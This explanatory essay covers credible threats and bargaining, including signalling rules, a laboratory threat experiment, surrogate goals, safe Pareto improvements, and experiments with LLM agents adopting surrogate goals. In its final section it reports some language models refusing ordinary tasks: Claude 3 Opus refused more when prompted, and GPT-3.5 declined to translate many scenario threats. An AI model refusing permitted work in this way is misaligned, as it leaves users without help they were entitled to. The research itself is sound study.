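Burning bridges looks more promising, because a sincere Ana never backs down and so could post a bond of any size without losing it. But an opportunist also gets her bond back if Ben believes her and stays away, so she has to worry only about newcomers who enter regardless. If the bond is large enough to make her fight them, she will decline to post it only if they make up more than 5/12 of all newcomers, her usual threshold for committing. Below that threshold, both sincere and opportunistic Anas post a large bond and fight anyone who enters, so Ben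 learns that Ana will fight but not whether she would have fought without the bond.

Sawada and colleagues find both effects in their model. Large penalties for backing down can separate determined defenders from the rest, or they can lock reluctant defenders into fighting, which leads to more wars where some challengers can't be deterred. Penalties that are too small encourage bluffing, and challengers who suspect a bluff sometimes attack a defender who isn't bluffing.

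Sawada and colleagues propose that a state commit to a rule for signalling before it knows how much it will care about the issue. The state stays free to fight or back down later. Because the rule already fixes what each signal means, a signal has to be recognisable but not expensive. The rule can even reverse the usual meanings. If the state will probably be determined, it is cheaper to require spending only when it is *not* determined, so that doing nothing shows resolve. Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce such rules. They cite the American DEFCON alert levels, which match levels of threat with visible and costly preparations, as something close to an existing example.

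Ana could use a rule like this if her motive changed from season to season. Suppose she gains from a fight only when second-hand nets are expensive, which happens in 60 seasons out of 100. She binds herself to light a lamp in those seasons and no others. Ben stays out when he sees the lamp and enters when he doesn't. They never fight, and Ana averages 8 and Ben 2, instead of the 5.6 and 0.8 they would get if he always entered.

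However, a more selfish rule would suit Ana better. She could also light the lamp in almost 24 of the 40 seasons when she would rather share. The chance that she would fight when the lamp was lit would then be just over 5/7, so Ben would still stay out. She would average about 9.2, and he would be back to about 0.8. Ben therefore needs to be able to inspect the rule, because it determines how much he can learn from the lamp.

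Even if the lamp is honest, Ben can learn from it only that Ana would fight, not that she is defending the bay. A raider who seized the bay last week and enjoys fighting could honestly light the same lamp. In Sawada and colleagues' model, the defender already holds the disputed object and the challenger wants to take it, so it is clear who is defending what, but in the bay that is part of the dispute.

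### Threats in the laboratory

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, tested how people behave in a game much like Ana and Ben's. The first player can share or grab. If the first player grabs, the second can accept or punish, and punishing leaves both with nothing. In one version, sharing gives the first player $7 and the second $13, while accepting a grab gives the first player $17 and the second $3. Across five versions, the second player gets between $1 and $5 by accepting. In half of the rounds, the first player had to grab twice before the second could respond.

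The 294 participants played in 16 sessions of 20 rounds, with strangers as partners. In half of the sessions, the second player could send a free-form message to the first. More than half of the messages contained a threat to punish.

| | First player shared | Second player punished a grab |
|---|---|---|
| All games, no messages | 41% | 30% |
| All games, messages allowed | 58% | 30% |
| Single-grab games, message with a threat | 66% | 43% |
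| Single-grab games, message without one | 46% | 18% |

Standard theory predicts that messages will make no difference, because a second player who cares only about money always accepts. Dufwenberg and colleagues explain the results by anger. In their model, a player's satisfaction is

own money − θ × frustration × other player's money

where θ measures how strongly the player wants to take out frustration on the other. Frustration is the gap between what the player expected and the best they can still get. Suppose the second player expected the first to share. After a grab, $13 has become $3, so the frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − 170θ and punishing is worth 0, so even a θ of 0.02 is enough to make the player punish. A player who expected the grab isn't frustrated and accepts.

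Making a threat can therefore make it true. If the second player threatens to punish and expects this to work, the shock of being ignored gives them a motive to punish. This is awkward for the "anyway" test, because a player who would have accepted the $3 before sending the message really does prefer to punish afterwards.

The players chose what to write, so differences between messages with and without threats may partly reflect who sent them. Angrier people, for example, may send more threats. But threats were still associated with more sharing and more punishment in an analysis that accounted for differences between individuals.

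The threats also worked better than the rate of punishment justified. A first player who cared only about money should have shared only if the chance of punishment was above a threshold, which was between 53% and 67% depending on the version. After a threat, the average chance was 43%, though punishment was more common when it cost the punisher only $1. *Threats* (2019), an early draft of the same study, mentions a smaller experiment in which only one of five threats that could be carried out was actually carried out. People do bluff a good deal, so Ben is right to wonder whether a threat is a bluff.

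Being able to send messages raised the two players' combined earnings by $1.05 on average, but the second players gained and the first players lost. The experimenters asked participants what they thought each player would do. The answers show that threats change expectations, but not whether the people receiving them thought they were being bullied or fairly warned.

### Giving the other side something harmless to threaten

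If Ben can't find out Ana's motive, he can still try to limit the harm a mistake would do. The best-known proposal of this kind is the *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that other people will threaten that goal instead of something the agent's owner cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea at the Center in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann describes the new goal as a "honeypot".

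In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example in which Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could instruct the agent in advance to treat Alice burning $100 as exactly as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob is unharmed.

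In the bay example, suppose Ana could respond to Ben's entry by sharing the fish and then burning equipment worth 7 to her. She would lose as much as she would by fighting, and the burning would not affect Ben. Ben adopts the goal of protecting her equipment, and treats its loss as he would a fight.

| What happens | Ana gets | Ben gets | Ben decides as if he got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben stays out | 10 | 0 | 0 |
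| Ben enters and Ana shares | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben enters and Ana fights | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Ben enters and Ana burns her equipment | −2 | 5 | −2 |

Ben gives way just as often as before, so an opportunist has no reason to object. But when their commitments clash, he gets 5 instead of −2. If one pair in eight would have fought, as in the earlier population of fishers, the average newcomer gains 7/8 of a point and the established fishers lose nothing.

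Ben makes the same choice about the equipment that he would have made about the fight, so he doesn't have to decide whether Ana is threatening or deterring him. He also doesn't have to judge how strong her position is, as he would if he wanted to pay her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

The proposal depends on two conditions. First, the surrogate goal has to be credible. Once Ana can only burn her own equipment, Ben gets 5 by entering whatever she does, so he is tempted to enter and let it burn. If she expects that, the substitute won't deter him and she will go back to threatening a fight. Ben must predictably stay out to save equipment he has no other reason to care about. An FDT or UDT agent should in principle be able to do this, since it benefits from the policy if others can predict it, but Ana still has to be able to make that prediction.

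Second, the substitute must not make committing more attractive. Ana gains 5 if Ben gives way. If she loses 7 from a failed commitment, she commits when she thinks the chance that he will enter regardless is below 42%. If she lost only 4 by burning the equipment, she would commit at any chance below 56%, and Ben would face more commitments. If she lost 9, she would prefer to threaten a fight. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, calls this requirement "threatener-neutrality".

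This condition is hard to meet when Ben doesn't know how much Ana stands to lose, an obstacle Baumann also discusses in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. Suppose half of the possible Anas would lose 4 from burning the equipment and the other half would lose 10, for an average of 7. Those who would lose 4 switch to the substitute and commit more readily, while those who would lose 10 keep threatening to fight. Ben then faces more commitments and still has some real fights.

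If both threats are equally burdensome to an opportunist, she has no reason to prefer the substitute either. Ben could give her a reason by yielding slightly less often when she threatens a real fight. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this option but point out that it could backfire if the other party ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence.

It would also backfire with a sincere Ana. Fighting is worth 6 to her and burning her equipment would leave her with −2, so she would never accept the substitute. A surrogate goal would therefore not prevent any of the 60 fights in the example that opened this section. It protects Ben from penalties that Ana would rather not inflict, which count as threats under the first test.

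### Improvements that don't depend on predicting the outcome

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalises the idea. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off. A *safe* Pareto improvement is a change to a game that is certain to do this, so the players can accept it without agreeing on what would have happened otherwise.

In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a commission. If both send an army to claim the desert, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, they get 1 each. They could also send only their leaders, without armies, and then rival claims would lead at worst to an argument, worth 1 to each. But a country without an army could not resist one that brought an army, so neither commission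 would choose this on its own.

The two countries can instead tell their commissions to send only leaders, and to treat two rival claims as if they were worth −3. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The commissions now face the same choice with the same values as before, so presumably they make the same decisions, but those that would have led to war now lead to an argument.

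Suppose each commission would claim the desert a quarter of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium. Under the old instructions, they would have gone to war one time in 16, and each country would have averaged 0.75. Under the new instructions, each averages 1. The countries don't need this estimate to see that the new instructions can't hurt them. They can see this even if Aliceland is certain that Bobbesia will back down and Bobbesia is equally certain of the opposite.

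This assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another is better whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more doubtful for people, because a commission that knows no war can result may become bolder, however firmly it is instructed to act as if war were possible. The commissions must also be bound by instructions that both sides can see. The parties may also have several safe improvements to choose from, some better for one side than the other, which gives them something new to bargain over.

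An outsider can't easily check what an agent cares about. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore look for improvements based on promises that others can check afterwards by watching the game. One such promise is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid changing anyone's goals. In their approach, the players commit to real actions that depend on the result of a *token game*, whose moves are only words, and then play that game. They apply this to a version of Chicken in which each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. One driver can also concede, which gives the other 8, but would never normally choose to.

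The drivers can use that option to build a token game in which a payoff of v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. The crash becomes −2 each, mutual swerving becomes 4 each, and the other outcomes become 5 and 3. For example, they get the 5 and 3 by having one driver concede and the other, who then has 8, hand over 3. Each driver does at least as well in every outcome as in the original game, and because the same formula changes every payoff, neither has a reason to play differently.

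This doesn't work in the bay, even if Ana and Ben can burn money or pay each other. The outcomes (10, 0) and (5, 5) both use the whole value of the bay, so no agreement between them can improve either outcome for one without hurting the other, and both outcomes have to stay as they are. But a formula of the form mv + b that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, including the −2 from fighting. If Ana and Ben agreed to replace the fight with something milder, they would change the game, and Ben might enter more often because he would have less to fear.

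Ana and Ben could get around this by selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on the token result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that when players can do this, safe improvements exist in almost any game where the total payoff varies. In the bay, it ranges from −4 to 10. Without an outsider, Ana and Ben would again have to change what their agents care about.

### Surrogate goals in language models

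Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether agents built on language models can follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, mostly with the help of GPT-4, and checked them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

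They compared four methods:

- *Prompting.* The model receives an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning.* The model gets further training on examples in which the responses to surrogate threats match its usual responses to ordinary ones.
- *Three steps.* The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one in a separate conversation, and then responds to the rewritten version in another.
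- *Three steps with a trained translator.* This is the same, except that the model has extra training in rewriting the threats.

The three-step method uses separate conversations to address the temptation that Ben faced. A model told that the threat is only to burn money may refuse more often because nobody will be hurt, so the model that responds receives only the ordinary threat.

The main measure was how closely the chance of giving in to a surrogate threat matched the unmodified model's chance of giving in to the ordinary one, based on 20 responses per scenario. Fine-tuning did best, the three-step method was close behind, and prompting alone was much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

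The researchers then tested for side effects. An agent that minds burning money in a negotiation shouldn't start objecting to an art installation that burns banknotes. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the three-step method changed the model's behaviour by roughly 1–5%, compared with a little over 5% for prompting, about 9% for fine-tuning, and over 10% for prompting when the model had to answer without reasoning first. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, only prompting lowered scores much, and only for some models. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower with the prompt, mainly because it refused to answer more often, while GPT-4's scores did not fall much.

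Overall, the results favour the three-step method, with some reservations. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, and all of the models are now old, so the methods might rank differently on newer ones. The scenarios were also simple: each had two parties and a choice between giving in and refusing. If Bob could answer the advertisements with a campaign of his own, it isn't obvious what the matching response to burning money would be.

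No real threatener took part, so the experiment didn't test whether someone like Alice would believe in the surrogate goal or prefer to target it. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each type of threat.

The people who wrote the experiment's scenarios also decided what counted as a threat. The detection step checks for a threat against the surrogate goal, but not whether the party making the threat is defending something of its own. The researchers did label scenarios in which carrying out the threat would be immoral, but they used the label to check whether training on those scenarios carried over to others.

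This matters little for the surrogate goal itself, because the agent only has to treat two threats alike. But the agent's decision to give in or refuse still comes from the underlying model. In early trials, some models tended never to give in to any threat, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the prompts to get more varied and sensible behaviour. With a perfect surrogate goal, an agent that would refuse both ScamCo and a bank with a valid mortgage would refuse them both in the same way when they threatened to burn money.
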